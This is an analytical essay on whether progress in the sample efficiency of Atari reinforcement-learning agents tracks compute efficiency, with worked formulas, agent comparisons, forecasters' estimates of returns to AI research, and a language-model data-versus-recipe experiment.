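The best batch size falls as the replay ratio rises, which Rybkin and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An agent that trains very often on its stored records fits them closely but gets worse at judging the situations it currently encounters, and smaller batches reduce how often it sees each record. The best learning rate falls too, because many large updates leave a network less able to learn later. Developers commonly tune these settings at one replay ratio and reuse them at others. When the researchers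 did this, the agents needed more data than agents with settings adapted to each ratio.

If the best batch size falls as s to the power −q, compute is proportional to

Dmin · s^(1−q) + b^a · s^(1−q−a)

The first term grows with s if q is below 1, and the second shrinks if a is greater than 1 − q. Raising the replay ratio can therefore reduce compute at first, while the agent still needs a lot of additional data, but eventually it always increases compute.

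The table uses invented constants: Dmin = 100,000 steps, a = 1 and b = 300,000. In the last column, the batch size shrinks in proportion to 1/√s.

| Replay ratio | Steps needed | Compute, fixed batch size | Compute, shrinking batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,300,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 400,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 137,500 | 2.8 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 118,750 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
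| 64 | 104,688 | 17 | 2.1 |

With a shrinking batch size, compute is lowest at a replay ratio of 3. A lower ratio takes more data and more compute. Above 3, raising the ratio saves data but takes more compute, and the data savings shrink with each increase. Going from 16 to 64 saves 12% of the steps and takes 76% more compute. Rybkin and colleagues found a similar minimum in many of their tasks, including those in OpenAI Gym, a standard set. They also fitted the formulas without the runs that used the most data or the most compute, and could then predict those runs' results.

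The best replay ratio for the combined budget C + δ·D depends on δ, the amount that collecting one step adds to the budget. If δ is zero, the best ratio in the example is 3. If collecting a step uses ten times as much of the budget as training on it at a replay ratio of 1, the best ratio is about 17, and the agent needs about 118,000 steps instead of 200,000. Researchers who use high ratios on Atari, where frames take almost no resources to collect, are treating the games as a stand-in for tasks where data is hard to collect.

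### A larger network or more updates?

An agent's developers can also save data by using a larger network. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* compares the two methods on simulated robots, with networks of five different widths and one to eight updates per step. It adds a term for model size to the formula:

D(s, N) = Dmin + (a/s)^α + (b/N)^β

Here a and b are new constants. If compute is proportional to s · N · D, reaching a given D takes the least compute when α times the second term equals β times the third. The same kind of balance sets the best model size in the Chinchilla law. Compared with agents that followed this balance, agents that put all their additional compute into more updates needed 26% more data on average, and those that put it all into a larger network needed 11% more.

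The balance matters partly because small networks can't use large batches well. An agent of this type learns from targets that its own network helps to calculate, and a small network calculates poor ones. A larger batch makes the network fit these poor targets more closely, so its estimates get worse on records held back from training. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a second network on the first network's targets, which the second had no part in calculating. Even a large second network did badly on the held-back records when the first network was small, and even a smaller second network did well when the first was large.

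The best split varies between tasks, and many combinations do almost equally well. The paper recommends starting with a larger network and slightly more updates. However, its measure of compute leaves out the batch size, because chips can process a whole batch in parallel with little effect on training time. Larger networks work best with larger batches, so this measure understates the FLOPs they use. Counted in FLOPs, their advantage over making more updates is smaller or may disappear.

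### 2015 to 2018: nearly the same network

The agents behind most of Dorner's trend were much more similar to DQN than the agents in these experiments were to each other. DQN and Rainbow, released almost three years apart, both have a replay ratio of 0.25, according to Schwarzer and colleagues. Such agents usually still used DQN's network, which has three layers that process the image and two that turn the result into estimates for each action.

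The compute per frame rose somewhat. Each time DQN trains on a record, it runs its network forward on the current situation, then backward, which takes about twice as much compute, then forward again to estimate the value of the next situation. This adds up to about four forward passes. Double DQN also runs a second network on the next situation, which brings the total to about five, or 25% more. Dueling DQN and C51 need larger final layers because they estimate more quantities.

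NoisyNets may have been the addition that required the most compute. This part of Rainbow adds adjustable randomness to the final layers so that the agent tries more actions, and it keeps duplicates of those layers' parameters. Schwarzer and colleagues found that NoisyNets made each forward pass take 2.5 times as many FLOPs in BBF's much larger network.

If Rainbow had both overheads in full, its work per frame would be about 3.1 times DQN's. At Dorner's rate of one doubling every 11 months, an agent released in October 2017, as Rainbow was, would need 7.5 times fewer frames than DQN, so compute would still have fallen by a factor of about 2.4. This is only an estimate from the agents' designs. It leaves out the larger final layers and doesn't cover agents that used other networks or replay ratios. But for this family, the data savings look large enough to have reduced compute as well.

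### From 2019: retuning Rainbow

The 100,000-step benchmark changed developers' goals. It was introduced with SimPLe, an agent that first learns a simulation of the game and then practises mostly inside it. After every 6,400 real steps, SimPLe takes at least 800,000 simulated ones. Its developers reported that it needed much less data than Rainbow.

Kielak (2020) argued in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency* that the comparison was unfair. Simulated steps can't contain more information about the game than the real steps the simulator learned from. But they let the agent make about 126 times as many updates for each real step, while Rainbow made far fewer.

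To test this, Kielak gave Rainbow eight updates per step instead of one every four steps, a 32-fold increase. Rainbow and SimPLe each did better in 13 of the 26 games. The retuned Rainbow's median score was 20% of human level, compared with 10% for SimPLe and only 2% for the version of Rainbow that SimPLe's developers used for comparison. SimPLe took more than three weeks to train, while the retuned Rainbow took less than a day on eight processor cores. Training times on different hardware are hard to compare, but SimPLe also has to train its simulator and makes about four times as many updates to the agent, so it clearly uses more compute.

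A second experiment gave a similar result. Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that learns from whole episodes, working backward from the last step, had beaten ordinary DQN in 20 of 25 games after 10 million frames. When Kielak let DQN make one update per step, the variant beat it in only 14.

The retuned Rainbow needed less data than the original but probably more compute. Dorner put the data saving from this kind of tuning at more than tenfold. The retuned version made 32 times as many updates per step, so a tenfold data saving would leave it using about 3.2 times as much compute (32/10), and a larger saving would lower that figure. This calculation combines two separate sources, neither of which gives a compute figure.

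Kielak's own scores suggest a slightly larger increase in compute. In the median game, ordinary Rainbow needed between 500,000 and 1 million steps to match the retuned version's score after 100,000. The retuned version therefore used one-fifth to one-tenth as much data and 3 to 6 times as much compute. Part of the data saving came from changes other than additional updates. The retuned agent began learning from its records at a time suited to a short run, and it reduced its random actions over 50,000 steps, half of the training period.

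Most of that additional compute may have been unnecessary. Another group's version, Data-Efficient Rainbow, changed other settings as well and made one update per step, which is four times as many as the original but an eighth as many as Kielak's version. In the scores that Schwarzer and colleagues list for it, it scores higher than Kielak's version in 13 of the 26 games and lower in the other 13.

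Ordinary Rainbow also needed between 500,000 and 1 million steps to match this version in the median game. This version made four times as many updates per step but needed only a tenth to a fifth as many steps, so if an update takes the same work in both, it used 40% to 80% as much compute. The exact figures are uncertain because the two groups ran and evaluated their agents separately. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary Rainbow's settings wasted compute when the goal was a low score, like the replay ratio of 0.25 in the invented example above.

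### BBF and EfficientZero

Making more updates eventually stops helping, because the network overfits to its early experience. SR-SPR, the agent BBF builds on, avoids this by resetting part of its network at regular intervals and relearning from the stored records. The resets made it possible to raise the replay ratio to 16, which is 64 times DQN's. BBF uses a ratio of 8, partly to limit the compute its larger network needs.

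Schwarzer and colleagues report the hardware and training time of several agents that learned from 100,000 steps. Multiplying the number of GPUs, or the fraction of one GPU, by the training hours gives the GPU-hours for one run on one game.

| Agent | Interquartile mean | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 50% | 84 |
| SR-SPR | 63% | 6 |
| EfficientZero | 102% | 34 |
| BBF | 105% | 5 |

IRIS learns a simulator of the game, as SimPLe does. EfficientZero also learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible future moves before it acts. It also used 512 processor cores, which the GPU-hours don't include. BBF neither learns a model nor searches ahead, and Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that it took at most a quarter of EfficientZero's runtime to reach about the same score.

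EfficientZero uses each step about 300 times, and BBF uses each step a similar number of times, about 260. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per step, but its batches are eight times larger than BBF's. The difference must therefore come from BBF doing less work per use, making better use of its hardware, or both.

BBF also reached human level in a fifth as many steps as SR-SPR, and it used slightly fewer GPU-hours to train for 100,000 steps. If SR-SPR continued training at its highest replay ratio, it would take about 30 GPU-hours to reach human level, six times as many as BBF.

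One change helped only with compute. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed NoisyNets, the score stayed about the same, but each forward pass took 2.5 times fewer FLOPs. This helped make the larger network practical. Trends in sample efficiency don't include improvements like this.

### Did BBF take less compute than DQN?

BBF matched DQN with 500 times fewer steps, but it used each step 256 times (8 × 32), compared with 8 times for DQN. Counting every reuse, DQN processed about 400 million records over a full run and BBF about 26 million. BBF therefore processed only about 16 times fewer records.

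BBF's larger network probably offsets the rest of the compute savings. Its image-processing layers are four times wider than in the standard version of the network. Most of them take four times as many inputs and produce four times as many outputs, so they need about 16 times as many FLOPs. BBF also learns to predict what it will see next, which takes more compute. It therefore probably needed at least as many FLOPs as DQN to reach the same level of play.

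BBF trained in about 6 hours on one GPU in 2023, and DQN took 9.5 days in 2015. These times don't show whether BBF used less compute, because its chip was much faster.

BBF's results give a more direct measurement of how much extra compute it took to use less data. With a replay ratio of 8, BBF roughly matched DQN on 55 games after 100,000 steps, which took 800,000 updates. With a replay ratio of 2, it reached that level before 200,000 steps, in fewer than 400,000 updates. The network and batch size were the same, so the higher replay ratio saved at most half the data and at least doubled the compute. In the earlier condition, k was at most 2 and m was 4.

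### GPU-hours are not FLOPs

The GPU-hour figures only roughly measure how much computation these agents need, because a small network often leaves much of a GPU idle and several training runs can share one chip. Some of the work also runs on CPUs.

In their study of BBF ensembles, Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's network five times wider for comparison. This should raise the FLOPs of most of its image-processing layers about 25-fold, but GPU-hours rose only 14-fold, probably because the larger network used more of the chip's capacity. With the same data, the wider network scored worse, with an interquartile mean of 72% instead of 84%.

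Their ensemble of five BBF agents did better, with 96%, and took 8.1 times as many GPU-hours as a single agent. The increase is more than fivefold because each member learns from the average estimate of all five. Calculating those averages takes 5 × 5 = 25 forward passes per update, and training the five networks takes the equivalent of another 15, for a total of 40. A single BBF agent needs about five, since it uses Double DQN. This rough count gives a factor of 8, close to the measured 8.1.

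To save compute, Feigenbaum and colleagues ran every agent at a replay ratio of 2. Schwarzer and colleagues reported a score of 105% for a single agent at BBF's usual ratio of 8. Making four times as many updates should take about four times as much compute. The higher ratio seems to have raised the score more than the ensemble did, with about half the compute, though the two groups ran their agents separately. An ensemble at a replay ratio of 8 would take roughly 32 times as much compute as the single agent at a ratio of 2.

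### Less time with the same data

Other recent agents train faster than earlier ones on the same number of frames. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) compares its agent, EMERALD, with two others that also practise inside a learned simulator. All three trained on 400,000 frames, and the paper reports their training times for Breakout on the same type of GPU.

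| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 37% | 146% | 75 |
| Δ-IRIS | 53% | 139% | 27 |
| EMERALD | 51% | 134% | 17 |

Overall scores are about the same, but EMERALD took less than a quarter of DIAMOND's time. DIAMOND and Δ-IRIS learn from complete images that the simulator draws, while EMERALD learns directly from the simulator's compressed internal description of each scene. EMERALD also predicts all parts of the next scene together and refines them over three rounds, whereas Δ-IRIS predicts them one at a time. If GPU time is a fair guide to FLOPs here, compute efficiency improved more than fourfold while data efficiency hardly changed.

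In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, EMERALD did better than Δ-IRIS on both measures. It scored 58% after 10 million steps, compared with 43% for Δ-IRIS, and processed more than twice as many frames per second.

Memory is another feature that can improve scores but make training much slower. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) studies agents with recurrent networks, which carry forward information from earlier frames. Many of the best Atari agents have this kind of memory. To train on one moment, they normally have to reprocess a long series of earlier images, because the layers that process images keep changing during training.

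Clark and colleagues' solution, RISE, sends the earlier images through a separate network that was trained on photographs. Because that network never changes, the agent can process each image for the memory once, then store the result and reuse it. They added RISE to Beyond The Rainbow, a fast successor to Rainbow, and trained the combined agent for 200 million frames on five representative games. It took 84% less time than the same agent with an ordinary recurrent network and scored 23% higher.

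Some of that gain in score may come from a longer memory. The ordinary version looked back only 20 steps, because looking back 160 steps, as RISE did, would have taken more than 300 hours. On 55 games, adding RISE to an agent without a memory raised its interquartile mean by 36%. These results concern agents that learn from 200 million frames, so they don't show that agents designed for very little data are slow in general. Of those agents, IRIS and DIAMOND are slow, but BBF is fairly fast.

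### From 100,000 steps to longer runs

Results at 100,000 steps don't show which agent needs the least data or compute to reach a much higher score. For example, the ranking of Dueling DQN and C51 reversed in Korkmaz's short runs.

Schwarzer and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained three agents for up to a million steps at a replay ratio of 2. SR-SPR began ahead of SPR, an older agent without the resets, but its lead faded by the end. Both agents' scores levelled off, so additional compute would have barely improved them, no matter how little compute the agents had used to reach their scores at 100,000 steps.

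BBF kept improving and remained ahead. After a million steps, it performed as well as Rainbow did after 20 million. To reach that level, BBF made 2 million updates and Rainbow, which updates once every four steps, made 5 million. Each of BBF's updates takes many times more computation, so although it used one-twentieth of the data, it probably used more FLOPs than Rainbow, as it did in the comparison with DQN.

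## Can the Atari trend stand in for progress in compute efficiency?

The Atari trend is a rough guide to compute efficiency between 2015 and 2018, when most agents used similar amounts of compute on each frame. It is a poor guide after that, because developers began to save data by using much more compute on each frame. The difference matters because forecasters have used Dorner's figure to estimate how much AI software improves when research effort grows. Some arguments about whether AI could rapidly improve itself depend on such estimates.

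### How forecasters have used the figure

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI estimated the returns to research effort in several kinds of software. For four of these kinds, they had only an average rate of progress. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in computer vision, every 2 years in programs that solve logical formulas, and every 6.3 years in linear programming, a common type of optimization. For reinforcement learning, they used Dorner's figure of 11 months.

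They assume that efficiency A and research effort I follow a rule from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ / A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. The returns to research are r = λ/β. (This r is unrelated to the number of times training uses a sample.) If effort I and efficiency A both grow exponentially, the growth rate of A is constant, so I^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Then r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. An r of 2 means efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

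The value r = 1 is a threshold if AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so I is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Epoch AI's researchers measured effort in reinforcement learning by counting the authors who published on it. Dividing the two growth rates gives r = 1.66, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 18 months. For a second, Bayesian estimate, the researchers started from a very wide range of values with a median of 1 and updated it on a single data point, Dorner's growth rate. This gave a median of 1.58 and a 90% interval of 0.46 to 3.67.

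The values in that interval imply very different rates of progress. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 77% as long at the median, so progress accelerates, and 2.3 times as long at the bottom of the interval, so progress soon stalls. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research, notes that the estimates above 1 are not statistically significant.

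A single growth rate also can't show whether the model fits. Epoch AI's researchers had much better data for the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency. Dividing growth rates gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full history gives only 0.83. Nobody can make the same check for reinforcement learning, so 1.66 could also be too high.

The measure of effort is also uncertain, because Dorner's trend comes from 13 Atari agents while the author count covers all of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's researchers point out that narrow measures of effort often grow faster than broad ones when a field is new. Counting only people who worked on Atari agents might therefore give a lower r.

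Even a perfect estimate would measure the wrong kind of efficiency for this model. The model's feedback loop depends on how much research a fixed set of chips can do, and Epoch AI cautions that "the reinforcement learning data is about sample efficiency", which isn't an exact match. An agent that learned from half as many frames doesn't need any less compute to choose its next action, and its training may not have taken less compute either.

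Other forecasts rely on the Atari figure much less:

- Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Eth and Davidson for a research organisation, cites Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months but notes that it concerns a separate type of efficiency. It also lists Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, as less relevant than the one for image recognition. The report gives most weight to language models, so leaving out Atari would barely change its conclusions.
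- *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of 1.25 for software, based on Epoch AI's survey. It names computer vision and chess as examples, so the Atari figure has at most an indirect influence.
- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define efficiency as the inverse of training compute and take its growth rate from language models.

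Cunningham and colleagues also count the compute that laboratories use for experiments as effort, alongside researchers, and weight each input's growth by its share of spending. This could matter a great deal for Atari, where the number of frames in the largest projects doubled about every 7 months. If half of research spending had gone on compute that grew this fast, and the other half on researchers whose number doubled every 18 months, effort would have doubled about every 10 months. Dividing growth rates would then give an r of about 0.9 instead of 1.66. The even split is invented, but it shows that the estimate could fall below 1 even if sample efficiency were the right measure.

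### Direct measurements of compute

Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which amounts to efficiency doubling every 16 months. They also made rougher comparisons for ResNet-50, a more accurate image classifier, and for systems that play the board game Go and the video game Dota 2.

| Target | Systems compared | Reduction in compute | Period | Doubling time |
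|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet and EfficientNet | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet-50 and EfficientNet | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| AlphaGo Zero's level in Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five's level in Dota 2 | OpenAI Five and a later rerun | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The estimates for the two games are the closest substitute for a compute measurement of Atari agents. For Go, Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero's full training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero also matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it reached the same level with about 8 times less compute (4.4 × 700,000/390,000).

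The Dota 2 figure is harder to interpret. OpenAI trained the original agent over 10 months, while the game's rules changed about every two weeks. The rerun started from scratch with the final version of the game and reached the same level with a fifth of the compute. Part of the saving therefore came from not having to adapt to a changing game. The dates are also uncertain. OpenAI's summary of the research gives the gap as three months, which would make the doubling time about 39 days.

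Each game comparison also covers only two systems, and Hernandez and Brown warn that one research group's progress over a short period can't be compared directly with a whole field's progress over years. If an 8-fold gain in Go in one year were followed by only a 3-fold gain over the next five, the average pace would fall to about that of image recognition. These figures show that game-playing agents can quickly become more compute-efficient, but they don't establish a long-term rate.

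Training data also takes more compute to produce in Go than on Atari. AlphaZero learns from games against itself and searches through many possible moves on each turn, which takes a lot of compute, so an agent that needs fewer games saves compute too. On Atari, playing takes very little compute compared with learning, so developers can easily cancel the saving from using fewer frames by making more updates per frame.

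The ImageNet result has even less to do with data efficiency, because every network trained on the same 1.28 million images. Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold reduction in training compute to 22 times fewer passes over the images and half as many FLOPs per pass. GoogLeNet, released in 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many FLOPs, so total compute fell only 4.3-fold.

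### Converting one doubling time into the other

The Atari trend can be converted into a trend in compute efficiency if the change in compute per sample is known. Total compute is the number of samples D times the compute per sample c. Suppose the number of samples halves every T(data) months and the compute per sample doubles every T(sample) months. After t months,

D = D₀ · 2^(−t/T(data))

c = c₀ · 2^(t/T(sample))

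Multiplying the two gives

C = C₀ · 2^(−t · [1/T(data) − 1/T(sample)])

Compute efficiency therefore doubles every T(compute) months, where

1/T(compute) = 1/T(data) − 1/T(sample)

The table applies this to a data-efficiency doubling time of 12 months. In all three cases, agents need 16 times fewer samples after four years.

| Compute per sample | Doubling time of compute efficiency | Compute per sample after 4 years | Total compute after 4 years |
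|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 months | unchanged | 1/16 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 24 months | 4 times as much | 1/4 |
| Doubles every 12 months | no gain | 16 times as much | unchanged |

If compute per sample doubles in less than 12 months, total compute rises even though agents keep learning from less data.

The formula describes the agents that set records for data efficiency, and other agents may use less compute. Developers who only want to save compute can keep using an older agent, so the best available compute efficiency doesn't fall when a new agent uses more compute. Compute efficiency can also improve through changes that save no data, such as a faster network.

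Rainbow, released 32 months after DQN, does an estimated at most about 3.1 times as much work per frame, ignoring its larger final layers. At that upper limit, compute per frame doubles every 20 months. With Dorner's 11-month doubling time for data efficiency, the formula then gives a doubling time of 25 months for compute efficiency. If work per frame hadn't risen at all, compute efficiency would also have doubled every 11 months. The true doubling time for this family of agents is probably between 11 and 25 months.

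This range is wide enough to change the conclusion about r. The number of authors doubles every 18 months, so dividing growth rates gives an r above 1, which implies accelerating progress, only if efficiency doubles in less than 18 months. If efficiency doubles every 11 months, r is 1.66, but if it doubles every 25 months, r is 0.73, which implies slowing progress. Even with the 11-month figure, r would fall to 1 if compute per frame doubled every 28 months, or rose about 3.3-fold in four years. A moderate increase in compute per frame is enough to change the forecast from accelerating to slowing progress.

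### The case for using the Atari trend

The best argument for using the Atari trend as a proxy for compute efficiency is that most agents up to 2018 used nearly the same network and made the same number of updates per frame. Dorner adds that more sample-efficient agents didn't generally use larger networks.

Dorner also argues that the additional compute was modest, because it grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest AI projects, which doubled every 3.4 months. But much slower growth could still cancel the whole saving. By the conversion formula, compute per frame would only have to double every 11 months. The relevant evidence is that the agents' designs changed little, and it covers only the period up to 2018.

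A second argument is Dorner's conclusion that sample efficiency improved at rates comparable to algorithmic efficiency in deep learning. Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months falls within both the Atari range of 10 to 18 months and the range of 11 to 25 months for compute efficiency in the DQN family.

The Atari trend also has few alternatives. The direct measurements for Go and Dota 2 each compare two systems over a year or less, whereas Dorner followed 13 agents over more than four years on the same 57 games. Anyone who wants a longer record for game-playing agents has to estimate compute from the number of frames.

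Together, these arguments support using the figure for a rough estimate of the period up to 2018, if the estimate allows for some growth in compute per frame. They also make it likely that compute efficiency in this family of agents improved at least somewhat as sample efficiency improved.

### The case against

After 2018, the Atari trend can suggest a gain in compute efficiency when there was none. In 2023, BBF matched DQN with 500 times fewer frames but probably used at least as many FLOPs. If so, its compute per frame was at least 500 times DQN's, so compute per frame doubled every 11 months or faster over the 99 months between them. Data efficiency also doubled every 11 months, so the formula gives no gain in compute efficiency, while the Atari trend alone would have suggested a 500-fold gain.

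The trend can also miss gains in compute efficiency. For example, EMERALD trains in much less time than DIAMOND on the same number of frames. The trend can therefore overstate or understate progress in compute efficiency, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove the error.

Another problem is that the trend may partly reflect tuning, which alone made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient. Dorner warns that tuning probably has diminishing returns and that good settings often don't carry over to new tasks. If tuning explains much of the trend, the trend is a weak basis for predicting what further research will achieve.

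Direct measurements of compute have a similar weakness. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall smoothly instead of in steps, the measured efficiency of the newer networks often rose 2- to 4-fold, with little effect on their final accuracy. But they could retrain most of the networks and give them similar settings, which Dorner couldn't do for the Atari agents.

The tasks are also narrow. Dorner measured progress on Atari games and simulated control, but not on real robots or in transferring skills between tasks. Dorner also chose popular tasks, which probably attract attention because progress on them is steady. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks with heavy investment and large known improvements. Both choices favour fast progress, so the two studies could find similar rates even if data efficiency and compute efficiency were largely unrelated.

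Similar rates are weak evidence in any case, because rates of software progress vary so much. Dorner's estimated doubling times range from about 4 to 24 months across tasks and target scores. For linear programming, Epoch AI's researchers use a doubling time of 6.3 years. For mixed-integer programming, Hernandez and Brown cite a speedup that doubled every 13 months for about two decades. If two such closely related problems can differ almost sixfold, the 11-month figure for Atari and the 16-month figure for ImageNet could easily be close by chance.

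These objections rule out using the figure as a general rate of compute-efficiency progress, or putting it into a model of AI research without a correction for compute per sample. The figure can still be useful for a robot that learns by acting in the real world, where each step may cost far more than the computation that follows it. In that case, sample efficiency is close to the measure the developer needs, and the main doubt is whether progress on Atari carries over to robots.

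Better reporting would make the proxy unnecessary. Dorner asks researchers to publish how many samples their agents need to match the scores of earlier agents. If they also published the FLOPs used to reach those scores, anyone could calculate both doubling times from the same training curves.

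## How much of the compute saved in image and language models came from data?

Better training data probably accounts for most of the compute saved in small language models since 2019. In image classification, where most developers trained on the same photographs, the savings came mainly from methods that need less computation. Nobody appears to have published a similar breakdown for the largest language models.

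Progress "from data" can come from a better corpus (data quality) or from a method that learns more from the same corpus (data efficiency). Either can reduce both tokens and FLOPs, so the amount of compute saved isn't enough to tell which one caused the saving.

### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, separated improvements that make compute go further from improvements that make data go further. They collected published results for more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers and fitted the formula

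accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = β + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, α and β are constants, and "images" is the number of pictures in the training set. The terms with the year measure progress. If C rises over time while compute stays the same, newer methods use compute more efficiently.

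One year of progress raises C by 0.159. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take an increase of 0.159/0.154 = 1.03 in the natural logarithm of compute, or 2.8 times as much compute. For data, the same calculation gives 0.019/0.063 = 0.30, or 1.35 times as many images. The compute side therefore makes up 1.03/1.33 of the combined growth, slightly over 75%. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

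The estimate for data is much less certain than the one for compute. The interval for the yearly data coefficient runs from −0.036 to 0.089, so the estimate isn't statistically different from zero. But at the top of that interval, with the other coefficients unchanged, the value of each image would have grown about fourfold every year, faster than the estimated progress on compute. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to use prior assumptions to guide the fit, because there were too few models to determine the data coefficients reliably.

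Data also had little opportunity to improve, since most ImageNet classifiers trained on the same images, and the formula includes the number of images but not their quality. The result therefore shows a lot about how methods improved on a fixed dataset but almost nothing about what a better dataset would have contributed.

### Language models: one total, many possible splits

Using more than 200 published results on two standard collections of test text, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models halved about every 8 months. This estimate combines growth in effective parameters with growth in effective data.

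Many combinations of data and parameter savings give the same total compute saving. If improvements halved the data needed every 12 months and the parameters needed every 24, compute would halve every 8 months, since 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Swapping the two rates would give the same result. After four years, compute would be down 64-fold either way, but the data needed would be down 16-fold in the first case and 4-fold in the second. It is hard to tell from published results which split is right, because developers usually increased model size and data together.

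Even a precise estimate of the data multiplier would mix two causes, because a cleaner corpus and a better optimizer both help a model learn more from each token. Separating them requires training old methods on new data and new methods on old data.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new corpora

Two researchers did this in an experiment published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program trained to recognize useful text. They trained models from scratch using combinations of these recipes and corpora, with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷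 and 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The researchers measured how much compute each newer recipe or corpus needed to match an older one's score on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing losses would have been unfair, because each corpus makes some kinds of text easier to predict than others.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the better corpora improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and the better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. A run of about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on the 2025 corpus could match a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs on the 2019 corpus.

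The researchers measured the compute gain from changing both recipe and corpus at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were independent, the saving would have been 12.0 × 3.7 = 44-fold. They also found that adding the separate effects of recipe and corpus explains 88% of the variation in benchmark score, but gains that add up in score don't have to multiply in compute, and here they evidently didn't.

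The split therefore depends on which change comes first. If the separate gains were measured with the other ingredient at its 2019 version, the figures are as follows. The last column gives the corpus's share of the 3.9 doublings in the joint gain.

| Order | Gain from corpus | Gain from recipe | Corpus's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
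| Average of both orders | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

Averaged over the possible orders, the corpora account for nearly three quarters of the saving. Even in the order that favours them least, they account for slightly more than anything else does. Erdil and Besiroglu used the same kind of averaging to divide gains in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data.

### Would the split be the same in larger models?

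The largest runs in this experiment used about one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which is roughly the scale of recent frontier models. The researchers suspect that better data matters less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so useless text displaces something useful, while a large model may train on messy text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat the filtered text many times.

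Corpus size could have the opposite effect. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs would use about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough. Above roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a run would need more tokens than OpenWebText contains, and the newer corpora would have an advantage in quantity as well as quality. At the scale of the experiment, the 12-fold gain probably came almost entirely from the models learning more from each token.

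Recipes may also matter more than the 3.7-fold figure suggests. Much research on models has gone into making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. A change that makes a run across thousands of chips possible may do nothing for a small run.

The choice of benchmark affects the result too. The Pile, a later and more varied corpus than OpenWebText, did much worse in the experiment. It includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions, which help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The corpora could rank very differently on a programming test.

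The recipe figure is the less reliable of the two because the researchers could search for good learning rates at only five combinations of model size and data, and used a formula for the rest. OLMo-2 came with recommended learning rates for small models, which may have given the newest recipe an advantage. The researchers say the real uncertainty is larger than their error bars show.

The experiment also covers only part of what developers do to improve their data. Most of the corpora are different selections from the same archive of web pages. The researchers didn't test text written by language models, material commissioned from experts or newly collected sources.

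### A better corpus is not a more data-efficient method

The ImageNet and language-model results seem to disagree about whether data matters, but they classify improvements differently.

| Improvement | In the ImageNet study | In the recipe-and-corpus experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A better corpus of the same size | hardly occurred | data |
| A method that learns more from each sample | data | model |
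| A method that needs fewer passes or FLOPs | compute | model |

A more data-efficient method counts as progress on data in the ImageNet study and as progress on models in the language-model experiment. Methods could well have improved mainly by saving compute, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, while better corpora saved even more. The results may also differ because images and text do.

A better corpus can save both tokens and compute for the same reason a data multiplier can. If each UltraFineWeb token is worth 12 OpenWebText tokens to a model of any size, the 290-million-parameter model needs about 480 million tokens instead of 5.8 billion, and its training compute also falls 12-fold, with no change to its learning method.

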